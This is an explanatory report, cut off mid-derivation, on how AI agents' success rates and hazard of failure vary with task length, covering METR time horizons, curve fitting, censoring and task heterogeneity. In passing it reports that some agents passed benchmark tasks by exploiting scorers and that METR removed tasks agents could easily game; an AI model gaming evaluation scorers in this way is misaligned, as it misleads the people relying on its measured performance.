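# How AI agents' failures and run times are distributed as tasks get longer

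## What is being measured: task length, run length and the chance of failure

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and since 2025 researchers have used this pattern to measure how capable an agent is.

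They disagree about the cause. An agent's risk of making a fatal mistake might be the same in every stretch of work, fall after the start of a task, or rise as small errors accumulate. A separate dispute is about how long runs last, and whether a few very long ones use most of the time and money. Engineers who study when machines break and statisticians who study how long patients live have worked on similar problems for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. It applies well to agents, provided one keeps track of what "time" means.

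### Three clocks

Human time is how long a skilled person needs for a task. It is a property of the task, so it doesn't depend on which agent attempts it or how the run goes. The number of steps measures how much an agent does in a run, where a step is an action or a unit of work that can be right or wrong. Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of a run to its end. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, measure the computation a run uses, and customers usually pay by the token.

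Suppose a person needs two hours to repair some data-processing software. An agent might do it in 40 steps and 12 minutes on one run, but take 300 steps and three hours on another because it keeps rewriting a file that already worked. The human time is two hours in both cases. On a slower server, the first run could take half an hour with the same 40 steps. A long wait for another program to finish also adds elapsed time, but almost no tokens.

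The best-known measurements use human time only. They come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025, usually cited as "Kwa et al.") proposed the "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that an agent completes with a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, corrects the common misreading that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR does not report exact agent times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up.

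METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

### Success, hazard and censoring

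An agent's success curve plots the probability that it completes a task against the task's human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define this probability as an average over all tasks of a given human time in a stated distribution. They assume that it falls steadily as tasks get longer, so each success level corresponds to exactly one human time, which is the time horizon at that level. Because the curve is an average, an agent could have a 50% horizon of two hours by always solving half of the two-hour tasks and never the other half, or by solving every two-hour task on half of its attempts.

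The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails in the next short interval, given that it hasn't failed so far. Suppose an agent attempts the same long task 100 times, and an observer can tell when each run goes irrecoverably wrong. If 20 runs go wrong in the first hour, the hazard for that hour is 20%. If 16 of the remaining 80 go wrong in the second hour, the hazard is still 20%, even though fewer runs failed, because there were fewer left that could fail.

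Constant hazard means that a run that has gone well for five hours is just as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just begun. If only 8 of the 80 remaining runs had failed, the hazard would have fallen to 10%, and a good record so far would be a reason for more confidence in the next hour. If 24 had failed, the hazard would have risen to 30%, as it does for a machine that wears out.

Now suppose a budget limit stops 14 of the 64 surviving runs at the two-hour mark. These runs are censored, meaning we know only that each lasted at least two hours without failing. The other 50 runs continue, and ten of them fail in the third hour, so the correct hazard for that hour is 10 out of 50, again 20%. An analyst who counts the stopped runs as third-hour failures gets 24 out of 64, or 37.5%, and will wrongly report that the agent deteriorates. Deleting the stopped runs from the data also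 inflates the hazard, raising the first hour's to 20 out of 86, or 23%, because every deleted run had survived that hour.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to account for runs that a limit stops before they fail. It counts each run until it fails or is stopped, then multiplies together the shares of counted runs that survive each hour. If that share is 80% in each of the first three hours, about 51% of runs get through all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The method works only if the limit stops runs for reasons unrelated to how close they were to failing. A token limit can break that condition, because a stuck agent may use tokens faster than one that is making progress.

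Most benchmarks do not record the moment of failure. They hold a pass or a fail for many different tasks. To extract a hazard from such data, an analyst treats the success curve as if it were a survival curve S(t), the share of runs still on course after t. The hazard is then the rate at which the logarithm of S falls:

λ(t) = −d ln S(t) / dt

This move relies on the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be as a separate short task. This assumption may not hold. If eight-hour tasks are harder than two-hour tasks from the first minute, the success curve will be steeper than the risk within any single run would make it. This report therefore uses different symbols for two numbers that look alike in formulas: κ for the shape fitted across many different tasks, and k for the shape of the risk during one task. Benchmarks like METR's give κ.

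### Three curves

Three families of curve recur in this literature. In each formula h is the 50% horizon and t is human time.

The exponential curve is the curve of constant hazard:

S(t) = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), with h = ln 2 / λ

Here the 50% horizon, h, is also a half-life, because the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h. An agent with a half-life of two hours therefore completes 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks.

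The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter κ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), with hazard λ(t) = ln 2 · (κ/h) · (t/h)^(κ−1)

With κ = 1 it is the exponential again. Below 1 the hazard falls as t grows, and above 1 it rises.

The log-logistic curve is the one METR fits:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), with hazard λ(t) = (β/t) · (1 − S(t))

The slope β sets how steeply success drops. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by 2^β, so with β = 1 it halves them. If β is 1 or less, the hazard falls throughout. If β is above 1, the hazard climbs to a peak and then falls, approaching β/t for very long tasks. An analyst who chooses this curve therefore rules out a hazard that keeps rising before looking at any data. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's version as a logistic regression on the base-2 logarithm of human time, in which the log-odds of success equal α − b·log₂(t). This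 is the same curve, with β = b/ln 2 (about 1.44b) and h = 2^(α/b). Slopes from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers use the same logarithm.

All the agents in the table have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Curve | Hazard | Success at 15 min | At 8 h | At 32 h | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | 92% | 6% | 0.002% | 39 min |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | falling | 82% | 20% | 3% | 18 min |
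| Weibull, κ = 1.5 | rising | 97% | 0.4% | almost 0 | 56 min |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | falling | 89% | 20% | 6% | 30 min |

With the horizon held fixed, a falling hazard means worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones. The two falling-hazard curves are within a percentage point of each other at eight hours but differ by a factor of about two at 32 hours. Telling them apart requires many tasks far from the horizon, where benchmarks have the fewest.

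### Light and heavy tails

The other dispute, about run times, concerns the tail of the distribution, which is how quickly the probability of very large values shrinks. A tail is light if that probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one run in ten lasts longer than ten hours. If run times are exponential, about one run in ten billion lasts longer than a hundred hours. Under a simple power law, in which the chance of exceeding x hours is 1/x, one run in a hundred does. With the power law, a few runs can account for most of the total time, and the average from a modest sample is of little use for planning.

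Weibull curves with κ below 1 and all log-logistic curves have heavy tails in this mathematical sense. However, an agent whose fitted hazard falls with task length does not necessarily have heavy-tailed run times, because the t in a success curve is a property of the chosen task and not a result of running the agent.

Any shape of success curve can occur with any distribution of run times, so the distribution has to be measured from the run times themselves. For example, an agent could have a log-logistic success curve with β = 1, but if a limit ends every run after 20 minutes, its run times have no tail beyond that point. Another agent might have a constant hazard in human time and yet, on one run in fifty, fall into a loop that lasts for days.

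Even when time is measured on the agent's own clock, a falling chance of failure does not imply a heavy tail of run times. Runs also end in success, so the chance of failing could drop towards zero while every run still finishes promptly. Run times depend on the rate at which runs end for any reason, and if that rate falls, the tail is heavy only if the rate falls towards zero. Suppose there is a mix of quick runs that average five minutes and slow runs that average an hour, with exponentially distributed times in each group. The overall rate of ending falls at first because the quick runs drop out, but it then levels off at one per hour, so the tail is light.

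### How METR collects its data

METR's tasks come from three collections. RE-Bench contains research-engineering problems in machine learning, HCAST contains a broader set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and SWAA contains very short software tasks. The original version had 170 tasks, and the current one, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily game the task. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer.

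METR hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times their attempts at the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. Its human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The professionals lack background knowledge of the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks its human times are probably longer than someone doing equivalent work every day would need.

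Using an arithmetic mean makes average times about 25% longer, according to a note for METR on the limits of the method by one of the original paper's main authors. The note also describes a censoring problem in the human data. A person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, but METR discards failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, put the failures back in and found that agents' horizons rose by 28–47%. That is a large correction, though it depends on how many of those failures were uninformative.

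To test an agent, METR connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the loop, and runs it several times on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by another research organisation, gives about eight runs per task for the original study. METR now does six, each under a token limit and a time limit. The scorer's output is converted to a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer. They also check whether the model had enough tokens, because a run that uses them all up is otherwise recorded as a failure in the same way as a run that goes wrong.

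METR then fits the log-logistic curve to each agent's results, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, and reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, which has only two parameters, so it is not a fully independent estimate, according to the METR note. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted slope can flatten and lower its 80% horizon, even if it has got no worse at easy tasks.

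The method does not work for a 99% horizon. According to the note, measuring one would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mis-scored. If 2% of tasks were faulty, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Where the measurements stand

METR's central estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has barely changed across revisions, but its uncertainty is still wide. On the original suite, METR put the horizon at 289 minutes (4.8 hours), with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Version 1.1 raised the estimate to 320 minutes (5.3 hours) and narrowed the interval to 170–729 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Metavert's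 *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, lists the model at about 4.9 hours. The interval still runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

The suite has too few long tasks to measure stronger models precisely. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of those; the human times for the other 26 are estimates. Only five tasks reach 16 hours, so solving one more or one fewer shifts the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above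 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

The October reading of METR's data puts the leading publicly available model's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. On a log-logistic curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so a ratio of eight implies a slope β of about 0.67. Because β is below 1, the fitted hazard falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, so the two curves would lead someone to set very different limits on which jobs to hand over without review.

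METR has since extended the suite and, on 20 November 2026, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no success level or interval for that figure, and notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The human times for the longest tasks therefore still depend largely on judgement.

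A horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. The METR note on limitations cites horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. Faisal reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. Naam put the 80% horizon on real-world tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

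## Fitting a success curve to tasks of different lengths

A time horizon depends partly on which curve the analyst fits. In its note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives practical reasons for using the log-logistic: it is easy to understand, the suite has too few tasks to support more parameters, and reproducing the analysis already takes about 300,000 fits. These are good reasons, but they aren't evidence that agents' success falls off in this way. Other researchers have fitted different curves to the same results. Their curves differ mainly in the predicted failure rate on tasks that take a person five minutes and the predicted success rate on tasks that take a month.

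### A half-life for agents

The simplest alternative has one parameter, the agent's chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that this chance is constant, which makes the agent's 50% horizon a half-life.

Ord models a task as a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. Suppose it completes any ten-minute subtask 90% of the time, and that failures are independent. It then completes an hour-long task 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and a two-hour task 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Doubling the length squares the chance of success. The subtasks don't have to be equal, because the model requires only that the chance of success depends on how long the whole task takes a human. An hour of work could be divided into six ten-minute pieces, or into a 20-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces.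 If agents do fail like this, they are bad at recovering from mistakes, since one failed subtask ends the run.

A constant hazard also fixes the ratios between an agent's horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where a constant hazard would give 19. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. However, METR read the 15 minutes off its fitted log-logistic curve, so it is weak evidence about which curve is right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a ratio of a quarter corresponds to β = 1, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost exactly at the value below which the fitted hazard falls throughout.

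Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. The exponentials fit some agents better than METR's curves did and others worse. Ord judged the overall fit about equal and preferred the exponential because it is simpler, but did not formally compare the two and said that someone should.

The human results already looked different. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, their success rate would fall to 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve. Ord's text gives 12.5% and 6.25%, which understates the gap because it halves the success rate each time task length doubles instead of squaring it. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. The human curve may also fall more slowly than a constant hazard would allow because it mixes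 people of different ability. The most able people account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the average could fall this way even if each person's hazard were constant.

### A hazard that falls with length

The formal comparison came in January 2026, when Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's results for each model and for the human attempts. Hamilton checked the estimates by refitting the curves to random resamples of the data and by fitting all the models jointly. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

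Each doubling of human time lowers the fitted hazard by about a quarter with κ = 0.6 and by about a third with the human value, κ = 0.37. With κ = 0.9 the drop is only 7%, so the hazard is nearly constant. The human value accounts for what Ord saw, because a Weibull curve with that κ and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours. Larger models had a lower hazard, but Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and κ.

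Ord changed position within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord points out that a better fit alone would prove little, since a Weibull curve can always match an exponential one, but was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the models attempted the same tasks, and METR measured those tasks with the same human times. An error in the times or an oddity in the mix of tasks would therefore push every κ in the same direction. A κ below 1 also comes from comparing different tasks and, as Zhao shows, is compatible with a risk of failure that rises during each run.

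Hamilton's data did not clearly show whether the Weibull or METR's log-logistic fits better. Each curve fit better for seven models, and the joint analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before considering the data, but considers any estimate of the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

### The same agent on three curves

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, about the most that METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite can measure. The human time at which it succeeds with probability p is:

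Exponential: h · log₂(1/p)

Weibull: h · (log₂(1/p))^(1/κ)

Log-logistic: h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

A Weibull with shape κ = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical of AI agents, and a log-logistic with β = 0.87 are almost equally steep where they cross 50%. They would be equally steep there if β were about 1.39κ, or 0.83.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.2 h | 14 min | 53 h |
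| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.4 h | 50 s | 118 h |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | 3.3 h | 5 min | 200 h |

A manager who can tolerate one failure in five would hand over jobs of up to two to five hours, depending on the curve. If the manager can tolerate only one failure in a hundred, the limit would be either 14 minutes or 50 seconds, again depending on the curve.

The gap grows because the curves approach 100% success at different rates as tasks get shorter. On tasks much shorter than the horizon, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to t on the exponential curve, t^κ on the Weibull and t^β on the log-logistic. Making a task ten times shorter therefore cuts the chance of failure by a factor of 10 on the exponential, 4 on the Weibull and 7.4 on the log-logistic. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability requires tasks that are 10, 46 and 14 times shorter, respectively. The Weibull's 99.9% horizon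 for this agent is one second.

According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. In the table it is about a sixth as long, because the ratio depends on κ and β. Hamilton gives ratios of 10 and 100, both for 99.9% success, which is evidently a mistake, so Ord's figure is safer to quote.

### How easy tasks move the horizon

In a March 2026 research note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tested how much the published horizons depend on choices like these. Most of the note concerns Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was the longest at the time. That horizon was so close to the length of the suite's longest tasks that few results constrained the curve above it.

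The note also explains the fitting mistake that METR had just corrected. When METR's code fitted h and β to the results, it also applied a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model has most of its results on tasks below its horizon, where it usually succeeds, so flattening its curve moved the 50% crossing to longer tasks. For weak models, the crossing moved to shorter tasks. The 80% horizon fell for nearly every model.

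Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect, and correcting the code didn't remove it. Barry took Opus 4.6's results and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

An agent can gain hours of measured horizon by failing one-minute tasks, because the fit heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Each outcome adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. A failure adds 0.69 where the curve put success at 50%, but 6.9, ten times as much, where it put success at 99.9%. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A few such failures can make a flatter curve the best fit, and flattening the curve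 raises the expected success rate on tasks of 12 or 20 hours.

Failures on longer tasks can distort the curve too. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the fitted curve below even the 95% interval for its results on tasks of 30 to 60 minutes.

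Barry tried several remedies. The first capped success at 99.5%, on the grounds that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. Barry also tried two other curves (a Weibull curve and one that approaches certainty much more slowly), a fitting method that punishes confident mistakes less, and smoothers that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, these choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. The horizons of other models changed less.

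### One slope for every model

To compare the curves on data not used to fit them, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time. For each model, Barry refitted each curve without the model's attempts at that family, predicted the model's success on those tasks and scored the predictions. Leaving out whole families matters because an agent that has solved one task in a family will probably solve its near-copies, so fitting to some of a family's tasks and testing on the rest would make any curve look accurate.

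A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model scored best, so that models differ only in their horizons. The Weibull, one of the smoothers and most of the other log-logistic versions scored almost as well. Nguyen and Fithian later repeated the comparison with twelve scores and a different way of splitting the families, and the shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on eleven.

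This means that about 230 tasks are too few to estimate a separate slope for each agent, even if the agents' true slopes differ, so the separate estimates add more noise than information. Hamilton's spread of 0.6 to 0.9 between the best models could be mostly noise. Noise may also explain a puzzle that Ord reported about Claude Opus 4.5. Ord expected the model to have a low, human-like κ because it had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other models.

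According to the web version of the half-life essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, halving the hazard at every length doubles the horizon at every success level, and no other change does. In METR's first study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. So agents seem to have improved mainly by failing less at every length, while the shape of the curve stayed much the same, which also fits a shared slope.

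Using one slope for all models instead of fitting one to each can change a single model's horizons considerably. Barry's figures imply a slope of about 0.60 for Opus 4.6 on its own and about 0.84 when all models share one. Moving to the shared slope shortens its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 and lengthens its 80% horizon from about 1.2 hours to 1.6. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, just under a fifth, so charts of the two differ only in scale.

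### Errors in the human times

All these curves treat a task's human time as exact. Barry estimated the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with measured times where both existed. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but most of the longest tasks have only an estimate.

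These errors flatten a success curve. Some tasks recorded as taking 16 hours will actually take five hours, and agents solve more of those, while some recorded as taking five minutes will take twenty. Success therefore looks too high on long tasks and too low on short ones. As a result, the 80% horizon is estimated too short, the 50% horizon of the strongest models is estimated too long, and the estimates of κ and β are both too small. Fitting data like these would give a κ below 1 even for an agent with a constant hazard.

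Barry estimated the size of the effect with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds extra random error to the human times, measures how the horizons change as the error grows, and extrapolates the trend back to zero error. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The unadjusted values are calculated from Barry's adjusted values and percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, adjusted | 80% horizon | 80%, adjusted |
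|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 1.2 h | 1.3 h |
| Log-logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 1.3 h | 1.4 h |
| Log-logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 1.6 h | 1.5 h |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 1.1 h | 1.2 h |

After the adjustment, the four curves nearly agree and the shared slope hardly changes. This also supports the shared slope, although the adjustment is rough. When Barry doubled the amount of error, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, shortened recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

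The Weibull row also bears on Hamilton's result, because its two unadjusted horizons imply a κ of about 0.50 for Opus 4.6, while the adjusted ones imply about 0.66. Errors in the human times therefore account for part of the apparent fall in hazard. On these figures most of the fall remains, since 0.66 is still well below 1, but nobody has published the same correction for Hamilton's other estimates. These errors affect the trend in horizons over time less than they affect the shape of any one curve. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertain human times in several ways, and the doubling time of horizons never changed by as much as 10%.

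Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of five research-engineering problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

### Length as a proxy for difficulty

The curves so far are smooth in the logarithm of human time, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian dropped. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length, using a spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces) that could rise or stay level but never fall. All 26 models in the data shared one spline and differed only in ability. A second version also gave each task its own difficulty, estimated from how all the models did on it.

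Difficulty rose steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. Both versions predicted left-out task families better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve scores. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so accounting for the flat stretch changes estimates of current horizons little.

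The flat stretch matters to anyone who reads a success curve as a record of risk during a run. It more likely appears because the 20-minute tasks in METR's suite happen to be about as hard for AI as the three-minute ones than because, as that reading implies, an agent working through a long task is almost safe from the second minute to the thirtieth and then becomes vulnerable again. Exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves cannot reproduce such a plateau, and a future suite could have another one at a different length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty is not guaranteed to rise steadily beyond the 30 hours that the data cover.

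Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length further complicate estimates of the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also gave each task its own difficulty and got two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

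The random-task version is the one that matches the definition of a success curve, and Moss first concluded that METR had overstated what agents can do by a factor of ten or more. In the discussion under the post, Barry and one of the METR paper's main authors replied that METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so its figure already approximates the random-task version. Moss agreed that METR's figure was not the average-difficulty version but did not accept that it was the random-task version. Barry had built a similar statistical model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models, and suspected that Moss's model had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Because analysts disagree this much on the same data, an 80% horizon deserves much less trust than a 50% horizon.

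### What data would separate the curves

Adding more tasks near the horizon won't settle whether the Weibull or log-logistic curve is the better choice, because the two predict similar success rates there. For the 16-hour agent above, they stay within about four percentage points of each other on tasks from 2 hours to 30 hours, the longest in the suite. At 30 hours they differ by less than half a point.

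On five-minute tasks, the same agent would fail 0.4% of the time on the exponential curve, 1.0% on the log-logistic and 2.9% on the Weibull. An analyst who already knew each curve's parameters would need about 320 different five-minute tasks for an 80% chance of telling 1.0% from 2.9% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 940 to tell 0.4% from 1.0%. For failure rates near one in 10,000, Hamilton says more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks are needed, ideally independent of one another. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks. Running the same few tasks thousands of times would not solve the problem, because a small set could easily leave out the kind of task the agent fails.

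Faulty tasks would spoil this comparison, as they would a 99% horizon. If 1% of the tasks had a broken scorer, an agent on the log-logistic curve would fail about 2% of the time, halfway to the Weibull figure. A small constant rate of careless mistakes, like the one behind Barry's 99.5% ceiling, would have a similar effect. A designer can guard against this by including easy tasks of several lengths, because a constant rate of mistakes or faults makes the failure rate level off as tasks get shorter. Otherwise, the failure rate keeps falling with each tenfold cut in length, by a factor of 4 on the Weibull curve used here and by a factor of 7.4 on the log-logistic curve.

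Ruling out the exponential would take fewer tasks if they were very long. On tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month's work, the 16-hour agent would succeed 0.1% of the time on the exponential curve, 6% on the Weibull and 12% on the log-logistic. Two or three successes in 50 such tasks would be enough to reject the exponential's constant hazard. Telling the Weibull from the log-logistic would take about 180 tasks, and their human times would have to be accurate. Most of the long tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added have estimated times, and a fourfold error in those would be larger than the difference between the two curves' 10% horizons, which are 118 hours for the Weibull and 200 for the log-logistic.

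## Using repeated runs to tell hard tasks from late failures

A fitted hazard that falls as tasks get longer has two possible explanations. An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, which is what Ord concluded from Hamilton's fits. Or tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, in which case an agent's successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. A success curve cannot distinguish between them, because it shows only the average success rate at each length.

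Running an agent several times on the same task can help distinguish hard tasks from late failures. A task that the agent fails in all six runs is probably too hard for it, but if it fails only three, it is making mistakes that it can also avoid. How often runs of the same task agree is therefore evidence of how much tasks differ in difficulty, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Once an analyst accounts for those differences, the remaining shape of the curve is evidence of how the risk of failure changes during a task.

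### Two kinds of task

Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. The agent's hazard is constant on both kinds, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Risk in the next hour, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| 1 h | 50% | 96% | 73% | 20% |
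| 4 h | 6% | 84% | 45% | 7% |
| 16 h | 0.002% | 50% | 25% | 4% |

The last column shows the hourly failure risk an analyst would calculate by treating the average success rate as a survival curve. It falls from 27% to 4%, although the risk on any single task stays constant, at 50% an hour for a hard task and about 4% an hour for an easy one. If all tasks had the same constant hourly risk and the agent succeeded on 73% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on 28% of four-hour tasks and 0.6% of 16-hour tasks.

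A Weibull curve through the one-hour and 16-hour averages has a κ of 0.53, which is lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for the best models. A 16-fold difference in half-life between two kinds of task is therefore more than enough to produce the apparent decline in hazard. Zhao happened to get the same κ from simulated data with a constant hazard and a different spread of difficulty.

For a supervisor who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, the risk of failure really does fall over time. After four hours, 93% of the runs still on course are on easy tasks, so the supervisor is right to expect only a 7% chance of failure in the fifth hour. But on a hard task the fifth hour is as risky as the first, and the supervisor sees few failures then only because few runs on hard tasks last that long. The supervisor would therefore be wrong to conclude that the agent needs help mainly at the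 start.

### The same problem in death rates

Demographers have studied the same problem in human mortality. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) develops life tables for populations whose members differ in their "endowment for longevity". Standard life tables leave out these differences and so underestimate how quickly individuals age. The frailest people tend to die first, leaving a hardier group at each later age, so the population's death rate climbs more slowly than any one person's risk. Statisticians came to use "frailty" for a hidden multiplier on an individual's hazard.

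In *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985), Vaupel and Yashin described the same effect in groups of people, animals or machines. They warned that a policy based on a population's overall pattern can be wrong if its success depends on how individuals respond. The supervisor in the example above would make this error by moving all the help to the first hour.

In a footnote to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord suggests that the point about people of mixed ability might also apply to agents, because some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. Ord's original half-life theory could therefore be true of each task even though the pooled data contradict it.

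### What a single curve can rule out

Zhao worked out how much a success curve reveals about k, the shape of the risk during one task. In Zhao's model each task has a hidden difficulty Z, which multiplies the hazard and has the same distribution at every task length. A task with human time t succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. As with κ, a value of 1 means a constant hazard and a higher value means a rising one. The success curve is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

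If that curve is log-logistic with slope β, k can have any value from β upwards, but it cannot be lower. To see why, let u = (t/s)^k. The average over tasks then has to satisfy

average of exp(−Zu) = 1 / (1 + c · u^(β/k)), with c = (s/h)^β

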